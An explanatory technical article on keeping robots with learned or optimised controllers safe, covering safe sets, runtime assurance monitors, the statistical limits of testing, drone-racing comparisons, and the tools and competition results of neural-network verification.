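# Isolating unverified high-performance controllers from the safety guarantee in robot software

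## How a robot is controlled and what a safety proof covers

A robot controller is the software that turns measurements of a machine and its surroundings into commands for the machine's motors. Many of the best-performing controllers are neural networks, which get their behaviour from training, or programs that solve an optimisation problem many times a second. Engineers can rarely prove that such a controller will keep the machine out of danger. They can either work towards a proof that covers the controller itself, or leave the controller unproved and place a small proved program between it and the motors, so that safety no longer depends on the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on using such a program, lists road vehicles, walking robots, manipulator arms, aircraft and spacecraft among the applications. Both approaches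 rely on the same few ideas about control and on a narrower definition of safety than the everyday one.

### The control loop

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a drone, an arm or a vehicle. Its state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines how it will move. For a cart on a straight track, the state is position and speed; both are needed because a cart one metre from a wall may be parked or about to hit it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) writes the motion as ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the command and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The function f is part of the model of the plant. The model also includes a description of what the sensors will read in each state.

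Sensors rarely measure the whole state. A satellite-navigation receiver, for example, may give a robot's position but not its heading. A program called a state estimator therefore combines readings over time into a best estimate of the state. The controller uses that estimate to compute a command, the actuators (motors, brakes, propellers) turn the command into force, and the plant moves. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

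The controller and the plant act on each other over time, forming a closed loop. This feedback corrects for gusts, friction and errors in the model. But each command also changes the measurements on which the next one depends, so a reasonable output for one input is weak evidence of where the system will end up after a thousand commands.

### The layers of a robot's software

A real robot runs several loops at once, at different speeds. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a quadrotor drone detects objects in its camera images about 30 times a second but updates its three-dimensional map only about twice a second. A planner computes a new trajectory around 10 times a second. Below the planner, a flight controller issues commands about 200 times a second, using motion sensors that may deliver 1,000 readings a second.

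*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which presents a programming framework for safe robots, describes a similar stack for a drone that patrols a city. The top layer picks the next place to visit. A motion planner then computes waypoints leading there, and a low-level controller computes the commands that fly the drone from one waypoint to the next. A mistake in either of the lower layers can cause a crash, because the planner may draw a path through a building and the controller may stray from a clear path. *SOTER* therefore splits the rule "never hit an obstacle" into two requirements: the planned path must be free of obstacles, and the drone must stay close enough to the path.

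Robot software usually connects such layers with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of tools and conventions for passing data between programs rather than an actual operating system. Each program, called a node, has one job. A node publishes messages to a named channel, called a topic, and any node that subscribes to that topic receives them. SOTER follows the same scheme. In its drone example, the node that steers the drone runs every 10 milliseconds, subscribes to one topic for the drone's position and another for the target waypoint, and publishes a control action.

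A publisher and its subscribers need no information about each other. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), the design paper for the current version, notes that a developer can observe any topic by subscribing to it, without changing the rest of the system. This makes it easy to add a program that monitors a controller. Stopping a bad command is harder, because the monitoring program must then be on every path from the controller to the motors.

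### Learned and optimised controllers

A neural network is a long formula built from sums and simple nonlinear functions, with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters, commonly by rewarding good outcomes over many trials (reinforcement learning) or by imitating demonstrations. A network used as a controller takes sensor readings or a state estimate as input and outputs commands.

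Such a network can be very small. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) built a quadrotor controller with 2,084 parameters that outputs motor commands directly. They used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 larger networks, each on its own simulated quadrotor, and then trained the small one to imitate them all. It flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. The network carries a memory from one step to the next, which lets it adjust to an unfamiliar quadrotor within milliseconds. The memory also makes it harder to prove anything about the controller, because the same measurement can produce different commands depending on the flight so far. A proof has to cover the contents of the memory as well as the motion of the quadrotor.

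Vision-language-action models are at the other end of the scale. They take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters, though a newer group has fewer than one billion (Kadam, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scales up to 552 billion. Its system passes the images and instruction through a large pretrained network, and a smaller trained network converts the result into a chunk of consecutive commands. In one set of simulated tasks, each chunk held 16 commands, and the robot carried out eight before the system computed a new chunk. The median delay per chunk was 216 milliseconds on four data-centre processors in a simulated kitchen benchmark, and 384 milliseconds when a real two-armed robot plugged in a charger. A cart moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.77 metres in 384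 milliseconds.

Optimised controllers compute their commands from an explicit model instead of from training. The best-known kind is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller uses the model to predict the motion from the current state estimate over a short period ahead, called the horizon. It searches for the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function within the stated limits, applies only the first command, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describes a controller for the MIT Humanoid that revises a plan of 32 stages about 90 times a second. To keep that pace, it runs a single round of its outer optimisation at each update instead of repeating until the answer settles. The command that reaches the motors is therefore an approximation, and its quality depends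 partly on the previous plan, which the solver uses as its starting point.

Sampling-based planners are another common kind. One example is the rapidly-exploring random tree, which starts at the robot's current configuration. The planner repeatedly picks a random configuration, finds the nearest point in the tree, and extends the tree a short way towards the random configuration if the movement is free of collisions. It stops when a branch reaches the goal. If a path exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but Gammelli and colleagues stress that no finite number of samples guarantees success.

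Desai and colleagues treat learned controllers, optimised controllers and off-the-shelf controllers from other suppliers as components without a safety certificate. Some of them misbehave in unusual conditions. Others may never do so, but they are too complex for anyone to be sure. The term "unverified controller" covers all of them and means only that the controller has not been proved safe.

### Safety as staying inside a set

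Control engineers define safety in terms of the plant's state. They write down the rules the plant must obey, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and the constraint set contains every state that currently breaks none of them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. Every state with that separation is in the constraint set, but being in the set now is not enough for safety, because in some of these states the rear aircraft is closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent can prevent a collision.

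A cart driving at a wall shows the gap between obeying the rule and being safe. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the strongest braking the cart can manage. The constraint set contains every state with d ≥ 0. Under full braking the speed falls to zero after a time v/a, and in that time the cart travels v²/(2a). It can stop before the wall only if

d ≥ v²/(2a).

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 1 metre to stop. If it has only half a metre, it has broken no rule yet, but it will hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second even under full braking. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed to 1 metre per second cuts the distance to 0.25 metres. Lee works through that slower case and notes that if only 0.15 metres remain, replanning cannot help because it cannot make the cart brake any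 harder.

The states that satisfy the inequality form the safe set under full braking. In general, the safe set consists of the states in the constraint set from which a given controller can keep the plant in the constraint set forever. Its defining property is forward invariance, which means that if the state starts inside the set, it stays inside under the closed loop.

One can check this by hand for the cart. The margin is m = d − v²/(2a). Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v, so m stays constant and a cart that starts with m ≥ 0 keeps it. At constant speed, m falls by v every second. No command can increase m while the cart is rolling towards the wall, so once m reaches zero, full braking is the only command that keeps the cart safe. Hobbs and colleagues cite Nagumo's theorem, a general version of this check. Under mild smoothness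 conditions, a set is forward invariant if the motion never points outwards at any state on its boundary, so the engineer can check the boundary instead of following every trajectory indefinitely.

The safe set depends on the controller as well as the plant. If the cart carries glassware and its controller never brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop from the same speed, and many states that were safe under full braking no longer are. Hobbs and colleagues therefore insist that safety is a property of the closed loop and has no meaning without a controller. The viability kernel is the largest set that any permitted controller could keep invariant, and full braking achieves it for the cart.

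The difference between the two sets also explains a weakness of model predictive control. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car that brakes too late for an obstacle because its controller plans over too short a horizon. Suppose the cart's controller plans 0.25 seconds ahead at 2 metres per second. A plan to keep cruising covers half a metre, so the wall first affects the plan when it is half a metre away. The cart needs a full metre to stop, so it is already too late to brake, even though every plan up to that point satisfied every constraint. A standard remedy is to require each plan to end in a state from which a known controller can continue safely, such as at rest. Lee's cart controller omits this requirement, so Lee warns that a feasible plan does not guarantee a safe continuation.

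### What a proof establishes

People often confuse four terms used in this field. Verification establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation establishes that it meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system works as intended. Certification is a finding by an authority or accredited body that the system meets the standard that applies to it. A proof that the cart always stops short of the wall is verification. If the real danger in the warehouse is people stepping out from the side, that proof is of little use, and validation should reveal this.

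Formal verification proves mathematically that a model or program satisfies a stated property for every permitted input, whereas testing shows this only for the inputs tried. For a robot with an unverified controller, the proof can take two forms.

One way to guarantee safety is to prove that a particular controller, acting on the plant, keeps the state inside the constraint set from every permitted starting state. For a learned controller, this requires neural-network verification, which uses mathematical tools to bound what a trained network can output. In the cart example, the engineer must show that the network always brakes before the margin runs out.

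The other is to bound the controller with a proved monitor, a trusted component that checks the state or the proposed command and intervenes when necessary. The proof then has to show that the plant stays in the safe set whatever the unverified controller outputs. This approach, called runtime assurance, can use a Simplex architecture, in which the monitor switches control to a simpler, proved backup controller, or a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as needed. On the cart, the monitor computes d − v²/(2a) and applies the brakes before this value reaches zero.

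Hobbs and colleagues favour runtime assurance because the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. They add that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller to begin with. Neither form of proof shows that a robot is useful, since a cart that never leaves its parking place satisfies both.

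Both also depend on a model. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes the usual form of a specification as a pair, made up of the properties a system assumes and the properties it guarantees in return. The cart's guarantee assumes that the distance reading is right, that the wall stands still, that the command reaches the brakes at once and that the brakes deliver 2 metres per second squared. Suppose a wet floor reduces the braking to 1.5. A cart that starts to brake at exactly 1 metre, as the proof allows, then hits the wall at 1 metre per second. The proof is still valid, but it does not cover this case because its assumption about the brakes no longer holds.

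Engineers can weaken an assumption by proving the property for a range of plants instead of one. If the cart must be safe for any braking between 1.5 and 2, it needs 1.33 metres to stop instead of 1, so it slows down earlier than necessary on dry days. Somebody still has to choose the range, and *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) gives an example from a working machine. The controller accepts a plan only if the loader, after following it, could still stop before reaching an obstacle. A short theorem shows that the loader then stays safe at every step, as long as it stays within a margin μ of its predicted position. μ is the largest prediction error in a set of recorded runs. On softer ground or with a heavier load than those runs included, the error could exceed μ, and the theorem would no longer apply.

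## Why one controller is rarely both high-performing and provably safe

Engineers seldom get high performance and a safety proof from the same controller. Some of the reasons come from physics, and others from the methods engineers use to build and check controllers. For example, a cart whose safety proof has to cover wet days also brakes early on dry ones, so it loses a little time at every stop.

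### The cost of a safety margin

Suppose an engineer knows only that the cart's braking deceleration is within 20% of 2 metres per second squared, or between 1.6 and 2.4. At 2 metres per second, the stopping distance is then between 0.83 and 1.25 metres. A provably safe controller must allow for the weakest braking and start braking when 1.25 metres remain.

If the brakes actually deliver 2.4 m/s², a controller with that information could cruise for another 0.42 metres before braking and still stop in time. It would stop at the wall 1.04 seconds after passing the 1.25-metre mark. The proved controller, which brakes steadily at 1.6 m/s² from that mark, takes 1.25 seconds, or 20% longer.

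This problem is worst for fast controllers because speed takes the plant towards the boundary of the safe set. The quickest way to bring the cart to rest at the wall is to hold full speed until the margin d − v²/(2a) reaches zero, then brake as hard as possible. That leaves no braking in reserve, so any error in the model, the sensors or the timing leads to a collision.

Desai and colleagues saw something similar when they sent a drone repeatedly round four waypoints, using the standard low-level controller from PX4, an open-source autopilot. That controller minimises flight time. It behaved well for most of the flight, but in fast manoeuvres the drone overshot and its path ran into obstacles. A learned controller flying a figure of eight usually kept to its path but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it.

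### Measurements from drone racing

Drone racing is a good test because a quadrotor must pass through a series of gates as fast as possible, and small errors end in a crash. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compares three controllers on one track. In trajectory tracking, a planner spends hours computing the fastest path for a model of the drone, and model predictive control then follows it. Contouring control optimises during the flight, weighing progress along a reference path against distance from it. The third controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to make progress through the gates.

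| Controller | Simple simulation | Realistic simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 4.92 s, 44% success | 0% success | 0% success |
| Contouring control | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.54 s, 50% success |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.14 s, 100% success | 5.26 s, 100% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

In the simple simulation, the fastest controller succeeded least often and the slowest succeeded every time. The fastest path uses all the available thrust, so the drone has little left to correct an error. An earlier team had made the tracking controller reliable on a real drone by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver. The controller then finished every lap, but its time of 6.12 seconds was 14% slower than the network's.

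That 14% performance loss comes from one particular thrust margin and doesn't measure the loss a safety proof would require. The study doesn't prove any of the three controllers safe, and the network failed in 15% of its real flights. A proof would have to cover the worst permitted disturbance, which might require a larger margin.

Learned controllers have since become faster. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions. Their drone reached about 100 kilometres per hour using one camera and motion sensors, with no external positioning system. A small neural network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Another team at the same event kept planning and control separate and reached 43.2 kilometres per hour in the main time trial, according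 to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). Both teams flew hardware supplied by the organisers, but their vision software differed, so control alone may not explain the difference in speed.

The Delft team trained several networks and found the familiar trade-off between speed and reliability. The most reliable network took about 23 seconds to fly two laps and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, with most of its failures caused by hardware or development problems. The network that won the time trial, in about 17 seconds, completed five of seven flights, which is too small a sample for a precise success rate.

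During training, the team randomly varied the simulated drone's properties to prepare the networks for errors in the model. Most properties varied by 50% for the slowest networks and by 40% for the time-trial winner, while some varied by only 15% for the fastest network. As with the cart, networks prepared for a wider range of drones were slower, although the team also changed the rewards between networks.

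### Requirements that no line of code carries

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A hand-written cart controller might contain the line "brake if d ≤ v²/3.2", and a reviewer can check that it matches the proof for braking of at least 1.6. A network may behave the same way without containing that line. The Delft network has three layers of 64 units, with 8,192 weights between those layers alone, and no group of those weights corresponds to the rule "do not hit the gate".

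In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that learned components undermine several assumptions of software engineering, including that specifications are explicit and that execution is traceable. They also want engineers to version a learned component's specifications together with its model, training data and operating conditions.

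Retraining a neural network makes it hard to tell which earlier test results still hold, because training can change every weight at once and leave no part of the network clearly unaffected. With ordinary code, an engineer can often work out which functions depend on a changed line and repeat only the tests for those functions. In Abu Dhabi, the Delft team produced its fastest network by training the time-trial winner further with different rewards. The old network's successful flights are at best weak evidence about the new one.

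This obstacle is serious for anyone who relies on reading code, but less so for a mathematical proof about the network's outputs. Such a proof does not require tracing each requirement to a line of code, and a program can repeat it after each retraining. The main difficulty is computing time, which in the worst case grows very steeply with the size of the network.

### Solvers that run late or find no answer

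Optimised controllers do not have this problem, because their constraints appear explicitly in the program. Their weakness is the solver, which searches for commands that satisfy those constraints. If the cart is exactly on the boundary of its safe set and the solver delivers the braking command 50 milliseconds late, the cart travels another 10 centimetres at full speed before braking and hits the wall at 0.63 metres per second.

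Whether an engineer can rule out such delays depends on the problem. In a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall, and solvers for common convex problems have fairly predictable running times. Most robots with complicated motion lead to non-convex problems, where the number of search steps can vary greatly from one state to the next. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a firm limit on running time is hard to establish for safety filters, which also solve an optimisation problem at each step, and that a late or failed solution can void the safety guarantee. Even their own monitor, which was designed to need little computation, took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, nearly 150 times as long.

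A solver can also finish on time without an answer. Suppose the cart slips on a wet patch and is 0.95 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, but needs 1 metre to stop. No permitted sequence of commands satisfies d ≥ 0, so the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. Full braking would still reduce the impact speed to 0.45 metres per second, but the programmer must have written that fallback separately. Some designs instead let the solver violate a constraint for a large penalty, which always produces a command but no longer guarantees that the command is safe.

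Requiring every plan to end at rest helps with both problems. If the cart moves as the model predicts, the unused part of the last plan is still safe, and the controller can follow it whenever the solver is late or fails. Safety then depends on the stored plan and the check that accepted it, so the solver itself can remain unverified. This arrangement is already close to runtime assurance.

### The statistical limit of testing

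If a proof is too difficult, an engineer might hope to show safety by running the controller for long enough. The amount of testing needed can be calculated from the acceptable failure rate. For catastrophic events on commercial aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, the test must be so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass it at most 5% of the time:

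e^(−T/10⁹) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have to run day and night for 342 years without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, a change to the software would mean starting again.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) argues that it is impractical to measure the reliability that life-critical software needs by testing. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies under test. The paper then examines three ways engineers might hope to shorten the test.

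Reliability-growth models predict a program's failure rate from how it falls as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six repairs. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The model does not avoid the need for impractically long testing, because finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years.

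Engineers can also test several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and let them vote, but this approach relies on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level required, because if joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. A monitor with a proved backup controller does not need independent failures, because its proof allows the unverified controller to fail at any moment.

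The third hope was accelerated testing, which Butler and Finelli dismissed for fast control systems, arguing that checking an input usually took at least as long as processing it in operation. Computing has changed this. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained drone controllers in a simulator that ran about 175,000 steps a second on one graphics card. If each step covers a hundredth of a second, that is 1,750 times real time, and 2,000 cards could simulate 3 billion hours in about five weeks.

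But those hours would be evidence about the simulated drone. In simulation, each of the Delft networks succeeded about 90% of the time. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones less well because the simulator did not reproduce the vision system's errors. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, a simulator would have to reproduce even very rare causes of failure at the right frequency, and somebody would have to show that it did.

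This limit on testing matters only for very strict requirements. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which 100 warehouse carts could complete in less than two weeks. If the worst outcome is a dented box, testing may be enough. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that the reliability levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

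### Why penalties in training give no guarantee

One response is to make safety part of the training. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two approaches to safe reinforcement learning. The first changes what the training optimises, and the second places a runtime-assurance mechanism, often called a shield, around the controller while it learns. The simplest version of the first approach adds a penalty, so that the training maximises the expected reward minus w times the probability of a crash, where w is the weight of the penalty. This moves the network away from behaviour that often leads to crashes.

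With a finite weight, however, some risk is still worth taking. Suppose late braking adds 0.02 to the cart's reward per run and causes a crash in one run out of 1,000. With a weight of 10, the expected penalty is only 0.01, so late braking still increases the expected total reward. A weight of 100 raises the expected penalty to 0.1, which is more than the gain, but the same gain would still justify a crash in one run out of 10,000. With a very large weight, the cart may learn to stand still.

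Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed weight with a limit on the expected number or severity of violations. A common method raises the weight while measured violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. The engineer no longer has to guess the weight, but the limit usually applies to an average over many runs, whereas a safety proof covers every permitted run. Even a limit of zero does not prove safety, because training estimates the average from a finite sample of runs. After a million simulated runs without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as about three in a million, by the same calculation used for testing.

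The training also covers only what the simulator contains. The Delft team trained all its networks with a crash penalty of the same weight, but the time-trial winner still crashed twice. Both times, violent manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. This made the state estimate badly wrong, and the network responded to a position the drone was not in. The penalty could not teach the network to avoid this failure because the network had received accurate states during training. The team fixed the state estimator instead, and the next three flights succeeded.

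### Whether the conflict is one of principle

If the cart brakes at exactly 2 metres per second squared and its sensors and timing are perfect, the fastest controller is also provably safe, since it starts braking exactly 1 metre from the wall and stops at the wall. Performance and proof conflict only when there is uncertainty, and better measurement reduces the conflict. If engineers know the braking to within 5% instead of 20%, a provably safe controller can start braking 1.05 metres from the wall instead of 1.25.

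Some of the loss would remain if the brakes really did vary unpredictably from one stop to the next. Every controller that is safe in all cases, proven or not, would have to allow for the weakest braking, and a faster controller would crash when braking was weak. Safety itself requires this part of the loss. The rest comes from the need for proof, because engineers add margin when their models are crude or their mathematical bounds are loose. Better tools could remove that extra margin.

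Some of the drone results support this view. To find out why the network outperformed the model predictive controller, Song and colleagues trained another network to follow the controller's planned path, with the same objective. It followed the path less accurately than the controller. Reinforcement learning had the advantage because it rewarded progress through the gates directly, which left the network free to choose a path with more clearance. An optimising controller with a better objective might therefore recover some of the lost speed.

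Kunapuli and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had also given learned controllers an advantage. Researchers often tuned the classical controller by hand, or for hovering, and did not give it information about the path ahead. The team compared the two in simulation, giving both the same objective, data and information. The classical one was a geometric controller, an explicit formula with a mathematical guarantee that its tracking error converges to zero. On a plain quadrotor, its position error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 12 for the learned controller. When the quadrotor carried an arm, the geometric controller scored slightly higher on the shared objective.

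The network still did better on agile tasks. When the drone had 0.79 seconds to catch a ball, the network succeeded 65% of the time and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.99 seconds, they succeeded 99% and 97% of the time, respectively. The convergence guarantee is also weaker than a safety proof, because it covers only the eventual error, not whether the drone might hit obstacles on the way.

Other work tries to tighten the loose bounds. Jäger and colleagues divide the operating conditions into ranges, compute safe regions for each range in advance, and let the robot combine those that apply at the moment, instead of relying on one region that must hold for all conditions. A robot on a straight path then does not need the safety margin for a sharp bend. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it from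 the start. On that view, a controller tuned for speed before anyone tries to verify it is a poor test of whether one controller can be both fast and provably safe.

None of this yet shows that a controller can be proven safe on a demanding task without losing performance. The most direct evidence would be a controller that has a closed-loop safety proof and performs as well as the best unverified controller on the same robot, with equal effort spent tuning each. The proof would have to cover the disturbances and sensor errors measured on that robot. A performance gap that shrank steadily as engineers refined the model would also support the counter-view. If the gap stayed wide even with an accurate model and tight bounds, the cause would be more fundamental than the limits of today's tools. The drone-racing comparisons cannot settle the question because they measure lap times and crashes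 and include no controller with such a proof.

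## Proving the controller itself

To prove a controller safe without a monitor, engineers have to bound every command it can output and then show that the plant stays safe under those commands. Tools can bound the outputs of some networks with millions of parameters. Tracking the plant's behavior over time is harder and has worked only for much smaller networks.

### How a tool bounds a network's output

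Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, so relu(z) = max(z, 0). A network with one input and two such neurons might compute

y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose an engineer must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would reveal no violation but leave the values in between unchecked. Interval arithmetic covers them all. It gives bounds of 0 to 2 for relu(x + 1) and 0 to 1 for relu(x), so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The upper bound combines relu(x + 1) = 2, which requires x = 1, with relu(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.

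The engineer can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at x = 0 and keeping x in the formula. For negative x, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. For positive x, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, which proves the property. Splitting alone would not be enough, because interval arithmetic on the positive half still gives an upper bound of 2.

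Bound propagation automates this algebra. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers, then substitutes the lines layer by layer to bound the network's output by linear functions of the input. In the example, relu(x) lies above the line x and below the line (x + 1)/2. Substituting these lines gives (x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1, so y lies between 0 and 1, without any split. The line at zero also lies below relu(x), but using it instead of x raises the upper bound on y from 1 to 2. Leading tools therefore adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

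In larger networks, even the best lines often give bounds too loose to prove the property, so the tool uses branch and bound. It first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing an input range or by treating a neuron's positive and zero cases separately. It then repeats the process on each part, where the bounds are usually tighter. A graphics card can process many parts at once. The search ends when the tool has proved every part or found a counterexample.

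Each ReLU has two cases, so the number of parts can double with every ReLU added. A network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ parts, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause holds, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network that outputs 1 minus the sum of all such neurons reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1 by subtracting relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) from the output, since this term is zero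 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network reaches 1 would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The worst case for verifying a neural network may not be typical. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, written as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools answered every puzzle within the limit of about 100 seconds each.

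### What the tools can verify

Verification tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. The benchmark consists of 186 questions about whether the networks' advice satisfies desired properties. In the original work, answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered every question within a limit of 116 seconds. They found counterexamples in 47 cases, so about a quarter of the properties do not hold.

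The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the competition's main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
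| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In some of the questions about VGGNet-16, the largest network, only a single pixel can change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound tightly with straight lines than a ReLU is, and the benchmark's designers had removed the questions that simple bound propagation could answer.

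An engineer who relies on such a proof also relies on the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, although no other tool proved more than 123. ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks, so some of these proofs may be wrong too. The benchmark cannot show whether they are, because its designers removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors, even though its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check, so that engineers need to trust only the checker.

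### Following the closed loop

A tool computes reachable sets, one step at a time, because a bound on one command does not show where the plant will go. It starts with a set of permitted starting states, usually a box with a lower and upper limit for each state variable. It bounds every command the network can output for states in that box, then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the plant could pass through before the next command. The set of possible states at the end of the step becomes the starting set for the next one. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the controller is safe for the period covered.

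Small errors in the enclosure can grow at each step. Suppose a plant has a single state x that starts between −1 and 1, and its controller outputs u = −x. At each step, the state changes from x to x + 0.1u. The real state moves 10% closer to zero each time, so after 20 steps it is within about 0.12 of zero. Interval arithmetic bounds u between −1 and 1, which puts x between −1.1 and 1.1 after one step and between −6.7 and 6.7 after 20. These bounds grow because the calculation treats x and u as independent, although a positive x always comes with a negative u. As a result, the controller wrongly appears to destabilise the plant.

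The shape of the sets causes further errors. If the motion turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. After ten such turns, with a new box drawn around the previous one each time, the enclosure is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the square itself has not grown.

Tools limit both kinds of error by carrying linear terms from one step to the next, or by using shapes that can turn and bend with the motion. CORA, developed at the Technical University of Munich, uses curved shapes called polynomial zonotopes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares CORA and three other tools on 23 versions of 12 control problems. CORA proved 14 versions, disproved seven and left two undecided. For one of the 14, balancing a pole on a cart, it had to shrink the range of starting states to 40% of the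 required width in each dimension.

CLIPPER, a newer tool described in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), applies branch and bound to the whole closed loop. It combines the network and the plant's motion over all time steps into one graph and puts linear upper and lower bounds on the nonlinear parts of both. It can split the range of a state at any step, as well as the cases of a neuron. With the same number of splits, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the starting range.

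| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Period | CORA, continuous time | CLIPPER, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | Proved in 3.2 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Unicycle-like car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Proved in 8.0 s | Proved in 79 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | Proved in 5.2 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 865 s |
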